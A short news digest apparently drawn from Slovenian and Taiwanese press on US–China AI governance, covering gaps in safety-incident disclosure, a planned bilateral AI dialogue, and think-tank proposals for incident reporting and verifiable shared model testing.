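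The American and Chinese governments may both know too little to send an accurate warning. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* ("How the two superpowers would tame artificial intelligence") reports that neither US federal law nor the White House Accord requires developers to disclose safety incidents to the government. China's government has more power over its companies but splits oversight of them among several agencies. Many of the country's best technical experts work at institutes that can't demand access to companies' newest models or internal records.

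China and the United States set their next AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China–US AI dialogue begins"). In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to prepare for pacing automated AI research through international coordination. The American think tank IFP recommends using the dialogue to prepare measures for verifying such coordination. As a modest start, each country could require incident reports from its own developers, and both could run the same test on the same publicly available model and compare the results. They could then try to prove to each other that they had run the test, without exchanging secret data.
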